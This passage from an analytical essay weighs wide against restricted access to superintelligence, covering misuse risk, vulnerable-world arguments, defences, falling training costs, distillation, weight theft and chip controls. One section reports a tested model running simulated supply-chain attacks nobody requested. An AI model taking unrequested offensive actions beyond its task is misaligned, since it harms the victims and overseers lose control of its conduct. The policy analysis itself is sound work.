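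The formula for independent risk gives a maximum number of controllers only if p, each controller's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, is known. Suppose the goal is a 90 per cent chance of a century without catastrophe. If p is one in a thousand, the maximum is one controller. At one in ten thousand it is ten, and at one in a hundred thousand it is about a hundred. Nobody has estimated p well enough to choose between these, so the evidence supports no limit more precise than "few".

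## The argument that wide access would enable catastrophic misuse

A government that starts a war puts its own cities at risk. An individual or a small firm with a superintelligence may have nothing comparable to lose, and there could be millions of them. Brookings (2025) argues that attention to war between great powers has obscured the danger that bad actors will turn AI and modern microbiology into weapons, separately or together. The case that wide access to superintelligence would end in catastrophe rests on four premises:

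1. A superintelligence could design cheap weapons that kill on a huge scale.
2. At least one of those weapons would have no affordable defence.
3. Among a great many controllers, a few would want to use such a weapon, or would be reckless enough to release one by accident.
4. An intent-aligned superintelligence would not refuse to help them.

If all four are true, catastrophe follows sooner or later, because it takes only one such weapon and one person willing to use it. The evidence for the four claims consists of arguments, a simple model and a few tests of current AI systems.

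The premise about refusal follows almost directly from the definition of intent alignment, but it applies more to owners than to customers. An owner can order the system to design a weapon, but can also tell it to refuse such requests from customers. Renting is therefore safer than owning if the owner wants to prevent misuse and the system can tell a vaccine researcher from a murderer posing as one. A superintelligence could presumably do this well, though some customers would be skilled liars.

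An owner could also choose a system trained never to design weapons, even when ordered to. Such a system would not be purely intent-aligned, and people who wanted a weapon would be the least likely to choose it. A law could require this training for every system, but someone would then have to check them all.

### Cheap weapons

Felix Choussat, who researches the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argues for the first premise in a series of articles. He thinks lack of knowledge has held back would-be mass murderers more than lack of money has. His example in *How powerful AIs get cheap* is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also spent heavily on producing anthrax, but it grew a strain harmless to people. A competent microbiologist could have told its members so. Few people with that knowledge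 want to help a doomsday cult, but an obedient AI with the same knowledge would help if asked.

Choussat expects the danger to go well beyond known diseases. He writes that once enormous amounts of machine labour go into basic science, it will quickly become clear that there are many ways to make cheap and extremely destructive weapons. He and others most often use the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Human immune systems and the defences of animals and plants might not recognise them.

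A weapon that spreads by itself matters more to this argument than one that is merely cheap. Choussat has also warned that today's drones can already find and kill people indoors, but killing twice as many people with drones takes roughly twice as many drones, so the attacker's budget limits the damage. An organism that multiplies can keep spreading without further spending, so a person with modest savings could in principle do as much harm as a state.

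Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could find a cheap weapon with no affordable defence, but this premise is hard to refute because doing so would require finding a defence against every weapon anyone could invent. Tyre's argument that an attacker needs only one undefended front has the same structure. The objection that winning on one front seldom wins a war is weaker here because an attacker who wants only to kill does not need to win the war.

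### Why individuals and small firms are harder to deter

Nuclear deterrence depends on a government's wish to survive. The threat of punishment can't deter a person who expects or hopes to die in an attack, because they have already accepted the worst that anyone can do in return. In 2015, for example, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others.

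Small firms are more likely to take reckless risks than to kill people deliberately. Suppose that a firm worth £20 million can save £2 million by skipping a safety check, and that skipping it brings a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £10 million, five times the saving. But the firm can't lose more than the £20 million it has, so its own expected loss is only £200,000, and it still gains by skipping the check. A large state bears far more of the damage from its own mistakes. A small firm is also likely to have weaker security than a government, which makes it an easier target for anyone who wants to steal a superintelligence.

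It is also harder to find out who was responsible. An epidemic might spread for weeks before doctors realised that somebody had started it, and the suspects could include anyone with access to a capable system and a small laboratory. Surveillance could narrow the list, but everyone being watched would lose some privacy.

There are nine nuclear states and about eight billion people, so a motive that would be extremely rare among governments could still be common enough among individuals to matter. If one person in ten million would kill everyone given the chance, about 800 such people are alive today.

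However, keeping superintelligence away from private owners would not remove the danger of deliberate mass killing. Governments committed the worst massacres of the twentieth century, and they would still have the weapons. They are less dangerous than private owners because nearly all of them, including the murderous ones, have wanted to survive.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have become good at inventing technologies but cannot uninvent them, and they have avoided a black ball mainly by luck.

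Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". When physicists first realised that splitting atoms could release huge amounts of energy, they didn't know how hard it would be to make a bomb. He imagines that a bomb had needed only ordinary household materials. Governments could have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would have rediscovered it. Governments could also have banned the materials, but that would have made modern life almost impossible. Cities would probably have become uninhabitable, since any of their millions of residents could have destroyed them.

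Wide access could lead to catastrophe because any large population includes a few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be ideological, religious or vengeful, or they might be insane. Laws and threats deter nearly everyone else, but even a tiny residual could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

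Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

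Bostrom treats it as an open question whether our world is vulnerable, and argues only that nobody should be confident that it isn't. Choussat goes further and calls the hypothesis "likely correct". If they are right to worry, superintelligence would raise the danger by drawing balls much faster, even if it were not a black ball itself.

The thought experiment's most important assumption is that there is no defence against easy nukes. It shows what would follow if such a weapon existed, and that physics doesn't guarantee one is impossible. It doesn't show how likely one is.

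One response would be to find out in advance which technologies are dangerous. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes doing this with a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. (Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion because she is embittered by her treatment in the Cultural Revolution.) A small group of controllers could ask their superintelligences to draw this map before deciding how much access to give everyone else. The map would also be a list of the best weapons, so the controllers would have to guard it about as carefully as the systems themselves.

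### How long a civilisation would last

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, opens with a passage about the temptation to explain the apparent absence of alien civilisations by supposing that they all destroy themselves. The physician John Sotos had turned this idea into a model in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). It has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups with the means to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. A civilisation's expected lifetime is then at most about

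1 / (E × P) years.

With a thousand such people and a P of one in a billion, civilisation would last a million years on average. With a million people it would last a thousand years, and with all eight billion, about six weeks. Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people biotechnology might empower in this way. Even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave, he got a median survival time of decades to centuries.

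Like the argument that a hundred controllers are more dangerous than two, the model assumes that risks are independent. Nobody has measured P, but it may be very low among today's experts. Becoming a virologist takes years, during which students acquire colleagues, a salary and a reputation, and dangerously unstable people often drop out or attract attention. Training therefore works as a filter. A superintelligence that gave the same abilities to anyone who asked would remove that filter, so the newcomers would probably be more dangerous on average than the experts. Wide access could therefore raise both E and P in Sotos's model.

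Sotos's formula also leaves out failed attempts. Most attempts at mass murder fail, and good defences would make more of them fail. If P is redefined as the yearly chance that a given person makes an attempt, and s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the expected lifetime becomes 1 / (E × P × s). If all eight billion people have unrestricted access and P is still one in a billion, there will be about eight attempts a year. For the world to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, no more than about one attempt in 7,600 could succeed.

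That standard is demanding, but it depends on P, which could easily be ten times higher or a hundred times lower. The formula is more useful for working out what has to happen than for forecasting. If access spreads to a thousand times as many people, either the newcomers must be a thousand times less likely to attack or the defences must let through a thousand times fewer attempts.

### Hardening, bargaining and input controls

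Restricting access leaves a few people with a great deal of power. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could help small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. In 2025 a commenter on the profile replied that some concentration of power was unavoidable. The commenter considered three ways of coping with cheap weapons without restricting superintelligence, and argued that each would fail on its own.

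Governments could make the targets harder to attack, for example with better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. The commenter objected that defenders would need a defence against every weapon that a superintelligence could easily design, and that it would be remarkable if one existed for each of them. Defences also take time to install, while releasing powerful models is irreversible. So even if good defences are possible, somebody has to restrict access until they are in place. The commenter still favoured investing in them, because each new defence raises the level of AI that is safe to give to everyone.

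*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post that defends a similar view, adds that an attacker can overwhelm a defence by launching two pandemics at once. It claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats, while the cost of attack grows only linearly. The exponential growth seems doubtful, because clean indoor air protects against many airborne diseases, including new ones, so a second pandemic need not double the cost of defence. But clean indoor air would not protect crops or forests, and a superintelligence could look for the weapon that existing defences handle worst.

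Bargaining would mean deterring possible attackers or buying them off. The commenter argued that deterrence has worked only because there are so few nuclear powers, and that with many more armed parties some bargains would fail. Terrorists may want the attack itself. Paying people not to attack also gives others a reason to make threats.

Governments could instead control the materials for weapons, as they do with uranium. But the commenter argued that a weapon's price has little to do with its power, since a nuclear bomb is expensive and destroys one city, while an engineered disease could cost far less and kill hundreds of millions. If the ingredients were common, inspectors would have to watch every laboratory on Earth and search for hidden ones. A government able to do that could more easily limit access to unrestricted superintelligence.

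All three objections are reasonable, but measures that each fail alone could still work together. Suppose that hardening, bargaining and input controls each independently stop 90 per cent of attempts, so that one attempt in a thousand gets through. With eight attempts a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 45 per cent, compared with almost nothing without the defences. If only one person in a hundred also had unrestricted access, and those people were no more dangerous than average, the chance would rise to about 99 per cent.

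This calculation is weak because it assumes the three measures are independent. A superintelligence helping an attacker would look for a way around all three, perhaps a weapon made from common materials that no existing defence could stop. Restricting access acts earlier, by leaving fewer attackers with that kind of help. This supports the commenter's conclusion that some restriction is necessary, though it doesn't show how much.

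Another participant in the exchange agreed that some concentration was probably necessary but was unsure how much. The participant suggested that if capabilities were spread fairly evenly, groups might be able to build defensive enclaves. These could save the people inside from a disease but wouldn't help anyone who couldn't afford to join.

The forum post suggests that, even with restricted access, ordinary people could use superhuman AI medical researchers to create new drugs, provided that a central authority had first made sure the systems could not help with weapons. The public would then be using superintelligence that only a few actors controlled.

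### The case for wide access

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, advocates "defensive acceleration", which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises a scenario in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He argues that a world with technology that advanced would also have extraordinary defences. If medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 and progress had kept accelerating, he finds it implausible that people in mid-2030 would lack a wearable device that could print and inject treatments. Anyone who discovered a new disease could send out instructions for tuning the immune system against it, and people could apply them immediately. Communities could make much of this equipment locally, without global supply chains.

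Buterin's point exposes a real flaw in many misuse scenarios, which assume that attackers will have the technology of 2030 while their victims have only the hospitals of 2020. But it offers less reassurance, because a weapon can begin to kill once one person has it, while a wearable device protects the world only once billions of people wear it. In 2030, the richest tenth of the world might have such a device while the rest do not.

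When a dangerous AI ability first appears, only a few leading developers have it. It becomes widely available later, as the cost of building an equally capable system falls. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She has proposed that governments use it to prepare, for instance by improving disease surveillance or getting software companies to fix their weaknesses, rather than try to stop the spread permanently.

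The first controllers of obedient superintelligences could make the buffer very productive by putting their systems to work on defences. But a buffer only helps if access stays limited while it lasts and if a defence exists. Toner and the people who want lasting restrictions therefore agree that access should be limited at first, but disagree about whether it will ever be safe to lift the limits. The case for wide access would be much stronger if a year of work by superintelligences produced good defences against every serious threat they could think of, but if they found even one threat with no defence, the limits would have to become permanent.

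In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued for broad access in an essay called *The future is for everyone*. Meta released an open-weight model the same month, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower the barriers to open models. Meta has a commercial interest in this position, as its competitors with closed models have in the opposite one.

Supporters of wide access can also argue, as one of Herd's critics does, that defenders would have better systems and much more compute than an attacker. This is a powerful advantage when both sides are searching for the same flaws. A defender with a thousand times as much compute should find most of the holes in a piece of software first and close them. The advantage helps less when a flaw is hard to fix. Knowing exactly how a disease attacks human lungs does not make them resistant to it, and a vaccine still has to reach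 people.

Some writers conclude from history that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defence by much. For example, the price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, giving hackers immensely more power, yet people still bank online. Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that some of the evidence for such claims measures the wrong thing. Deaths in combat can be high even when defence has the advantage, because wars then last longer, as the First World War did. Changes in territory might be a better guide, and over the long run the most powerful states have come to control more and more of it. Both measures also concern states, and the balance between two armies could stay the same while the number of people that one person can kill rose enormously.

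Cryptography is perhaps the best precedent for letting a powerful technology spread. Choussat describes how governments kept a near-monopoly on it for over thirty years, until academic researchers rediscovered the main methods in the late 1970s and cheap computers made them available to everyone. Controls had collapsed by 2000, which led to secure banking and private messages but also gave criminals some useful tools. Choussat accepts that this was a good outcome, but he attributes it to the fact that cryptography mostly protects people. If cheap computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen, he argues, the researchers who published their methods would have caused a national security disaster. The precedent shows that controls can fail and that their failure is harmless when the technology favours defence, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence would favour defence.

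One commenter on the forum post about offence-dominant weapons objected to keeping dangerous weapons from ordinary people. The commenter argued that democracy basically exists because the masses became politically relevant once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. Economic usefulness had never protected them, since a slave can mine diamonds and remain a slave. The commenter concluded that cheap weapons that favour attackers are a good thing, because if only a few powerful actors can threaten anyone, they will treat everyone else like the people of North Korea. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* gives a different history, in which rulers held back because they depended on the people they governed and because their own information and power were limited. It concludes that a world with broad access to AI that can invent weapons and build better AI is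 unlikely to remain stable.

The commenter is right that people who can't threaten their rulers are in danger. A gun could help them, because a peasant could kill a knight with it and spare the village. A self-spreading disease can threaten rulers only by threatening everybody, so it is most useful to someone who doesn't mind killing bystanders and of little use to ordinary people in a dispute with their government.

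### What tests of present systems show

Experiments have begun to test only the first premise, that AI can put mass killing within reach of people who lack the skill for it. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent).

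Too few participants succeeded for the trial to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6 times. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It also suggests that lack of manual skill is an obstacle in its own right, because nearly everyone failed even with plenty of information.

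A superintelligence could get around that obstacle in ways the trial didn't test. It might watch a novice's hands through a camera and correct each mistake, run an automated laboratory without a novice, or find a weapon that takes less skill to make. It might also find that no such weapon exists. The participants followed a known procedure, so their results don't show what a far more intelligent system could invent.

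The evidence points to faster progress in cybersecurity. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that performance on its cyber tasks had exceeded the earlier trend. The institute later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

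Nobody had asked either model to attack those targets, so the result is partly a failure of obedience. Fixing that failure would stop the unrequested attacks, but an owner could still order one because the ability would remain. The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may reflect a greater willingness to go beyond the task as well as greater skill, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

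Even a perfect score in such a test would not settle the second premise, because software is unusually easy to defend. Developers can run the same AI on their own code before releasing it, and can send a repair to a billion machines overnight, which is far faster than anyone could protect as many people from a biological threat. The biology trial also measured only what novices could make, and did not include anyone trying to stop it from spreading.

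## Costs and bottlenecks that limit the number without any agreement

Even if governments signed no treaty, sabotaged nobody and let anyone build a superintelligence, most of the world would be unable to afford one at first. Nobody knows what one would cost, so the evidence comes from often rough measurements of present AI systems and extrapolations from them.

### What a newcomer would need

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Training a single model takes only part of that budget. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. If the same proportions hold in 2026, the year's final training runs will cost less than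 $12.5 billion in total.

Developers run experiments to find out what to train. A newcomer with a leaked recipe could skip many of them, which might save it billions of dollars.

A government with the money might still be unable to get the chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the advanced ones, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A new customer also has to compete with very large ones. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

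Ownership of the existing chips is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies' combined share had fallen to just over 5 per cent, equivalent to about a million H100s, which is fewer than OpenAI alone was using. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap.

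| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

A newcomer can rent chips from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there is plenty to rent in principle. But the total supply still limits the number of projects. If a superintelligence project needed a million H100s, the world's stock of about 20 million could support at most 20 projects, and only if nobody used the chips for anything else.

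Electricity is mainly an obstacle for firms and small countries. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. All the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A small country would struggle to supply 2 gigawatts, but that is only about 0.2 per cent of the electricity China already uses.

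Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A rich state could match those salaries. And if AI systems learned to do the research, anyone with such a system and enough chips could run more copies instead of hiring people.

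Keeping methods unpublished seems to protect a lead for months, not years. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals followed within months, sometimes using much less compute, helped by knowing that it could be done.

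### Ways around the expense

Someone who steals a superintelligence's weights avoids the cost of research and training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. A thief with a thousandth of the owner's chips could run roughly a thousandth as many copies, which would be a serious handicap in an arms race but might not hinder someone who wanted the design of a single disease.

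A second route, often called distillation, is to buy access to a leading model, ask it many questions, and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

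Distilled copies are worse than the original, especially if they are much smaller. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Ho guesses that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could use distillation to narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not close it. Distillation also depends on the leader selling access. A government that kept its superintelligence for its own use would give up that revenue but prevent others from distilling the model.

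When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

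The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight models*). All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

The lag is easy to misjudge from headlines. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. The release doesn't contradict his estimate, because a model can catch up on ordinary benchmarks and still be behind in hacking. Epoch AI's October figure for a Chinese model is at the low end of Amodei's range.

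This route depends on some developer choosing to release its model weights. Meta has gone back and forth on doing so, and Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models. If no developer ever released the weights of a superintelligence, the lag of open models would be a poor guide to how soon others could have one.

### How fast the price falls

Even without theft or published weights, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. For example, training a program to recognise the objects in photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

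Cheaper chips account for part of the fall in cost, about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Better methods and data account for most of the rest. Estimates of their contribution differ widely, partly because the estimates measure different things.

The lowest of the three main estimates is about 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a formula for a language model's error in predicting text:

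L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D were. A, B, α and β are constants. A better method has the same effect as a larger model or more data, so the researchers let the effective values of N and D grow each year and estimated the rate of growth. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the later stages that have recently produced much of the improvement in reasoning.

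Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about 6x in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. They then measured how much compute alone raises the score by comparing models within families built by the same methods with different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and the estimates from them differed widely. The plausible range is therefore 1x to 50x, where 1x would mean that methods are not improving at all.

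The highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year, is for developers catching up to a level of capability that another has already reached. They can learn from the first model's example, copy its methods and train on its outputs, so their costs may fall faster than the leader's. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks, from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several levels on a public capability index. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and an average using the author's own weights for the levels was about 60x. Overall, the author expected a rate of 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate would be between 2x and 200x.

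In the discussion below the post, a commenter argued that two wastefully trained models had inflated the result. The author removed them and still got 44x and 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also worried, with more reason, that the average depends heavily on a few odd cases, since the rates for individual levels ran from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. Later models may also be better tuned to the tests, and models that reason at length move some of the expense from training to use. Even so, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13x over the next year for one level of capability, and the author thought that quite likely.

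The rate of catching up is more relevant to the spread of superintelligence, and the median of 16x seems a safer guide to it than 60x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough guess of 10x a year for the overall rate, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x and the caveat that the guess might change for trivial reasons.

Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $10 billion to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it will reach a lower price after

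log(today's cost / lower price) / log(g) years.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $1 billion | Years to $100 million | Years to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times a little. If better methods cut the price 3x a year and better hardware cut it a further 1.3x, it would reach $10 million after about 5.1 years instead of 6.3. The number of possible projects would rise as quickly as the number of chips needed for each one fell. If each project needed a million H100s today and that requirement fell threefold a year, the present stock of chips could support about 540 projects in three years, compared with 20 now.

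Choussat's *How powerful AIs get cheap* is about this decline. He expects strong models to spread if governments do little, because prices will fall and more people will build or steal them. He thinks the world might cope with several superintelligences, perhaps including some owned by blocs of states, but not with one for everybody who can afford a $100 million training run. On the figures above, the price would fall to that level about one to four years after the first $10 billion system.

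Costs may fall more slowly for small developers, because some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If much of the measured progress came from improvements like this, a developer with $10 million would benefit less from them than one with $10 billion. But *Is the cat out of the bag?*, a forum post about who knows how to make AGI, argues that if compute keeps getting cheaper for a few more decades, almost anyone might be able to blunder into AGI by the simplest methods, without knowing any secrets.

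### A fixed level or the gap to the leader

Better efficiency helps the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues separate an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more for the same money. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on training, a newcomer spends $10 million, and costs fall threefold a year for both. After 6.3 years, the newcomer can train a model that matches the leader's current one. By then, the leader can train a model that would cost $10 trillion today, so the newcomer is still behind by a factor of a thousand.

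If a newcomer becomes dangerous by reaching a fixed level of capability, it does so after 6.3 years, and high costs have only delayed the danger. The newcomer may never become dangerous if what matters is its gap to the leader.

A self-spreading disease is closest to the first case. Somebody designing one needs only a superintelligence good enough to get past the defences people have at the time, not the best one available. In a smaller example from October 2026, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Better models existed and the fixes were already written, but neither protected users who were still waiting for the update.

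The dangerous level can also rise if the leaders build defences before a capability spreads, during the interval Toner calls the adaptation buffer. If a superintelligence spread as fast as today's open-weight models catch up, the buffer would last four to seven months, which is very little time for a defence such as vaccinating eight billion people.

A disarming strike is closer to the second case. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attacker wins by finishing its weapon before its rival has a defence, so a newcomer years behind is more likely to be attacked than to attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that in direct competition even a small advantage can bring very large rewards.

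Extra capability does not always help. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program for that task would add almost nothing. Extra capability may also stop helping once a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that even a superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, a country whose nuclear force can survive an attack does not need to match the leader. A latecomer could then refuse the leader's orders even if it were too weak to conquer anyone.

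### What recursive self-improvement would change

Followers have stayed roughly three to seven months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. Recursive self-improvement could make a lag of the same length matter far more. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half as much. If it doubles every month, the same follower has a sixteenth. If progress then slows to one doubling every four years, a four-month lag leaves the follower only about 6 per cent behind.

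There is a good case that the lead, measured in months, would also grow. Ho points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, so the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in compute did not. If its system was worth more as a researcher than as a product, a leader would also have less reason to sell access, and without access rivals could not train on the system's answers. Secrets would be easier to keep if copies of an obedient AI did the research, because they would not take ideas to rivals as employees do when they change jobs. Leading firms have also raised their spending faster than others, and some improvements work best in large training runs, which favours the firms that can afford those runs.

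One reason the lead might stay small is that self-improvement might not accelerate. It would do so only if each increase in AI research effort improved the software enough to support a larger increase in the next round. Epoch AI reports that estimates of this return fall on both sides of that threshold. Experiments also need chips, and better software can't quickly produce more of them. Followers could automate their research too, with systems only a few months older, and a single theft might give them the leader's automated researcher and its discoveries. A leader might also choose to slow down. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model would use up about a third of a four-month lead if nobody else waited.

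The record so far suggests that any lead will be small, but it comes from a period when AI helped only moderately with research and the leaders sold access to nearly everyone. Both conditions could change before anyone builds a superintelligence. There are already slight signs that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag rose from three months to four, and Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

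If the danger depends on how far latecomers trail the leader, a widening lead would make them less important and might leave one controller far ahead of the rest. But if any system above a fixed level of capability is dangerous, a widening lead does not stop latecomers from reaching that level. The $10 million newcomer in the example would reach it in 6.3 years, however far ahead the leader was. Self-improvement could bring that date forward if the leader's discoveries leaked. It could push the date back only if the leader used its system to build defences or to stop the newcomer, and cost barriers would not ensure that it did.

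## Agreements and enforcement against new controllers

To keep latecomers out, the existing controllers would have to find new projects, deny them something they need, and be ready to use force if that failed. Governments have done all this for decades to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and their record is the best evidence available. The other evidence consists of proposals, some for hardware that was still at the design stage in 2025, and a few measures that governments and developers had taken by December 2026.

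### Knowing where the chips are

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips, tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips instead of selling them on. If a firm in Singapore bought chips legally and passed them to a buyer in China, inspectors would find them missing.

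Unlike uranium, a chip can also report its location. By timing signals from several known places, it can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Its maker could program it to stop working in the wrong country, to require regular licence renewal, or to connect only to approved chips so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, but not to provide perfect security.

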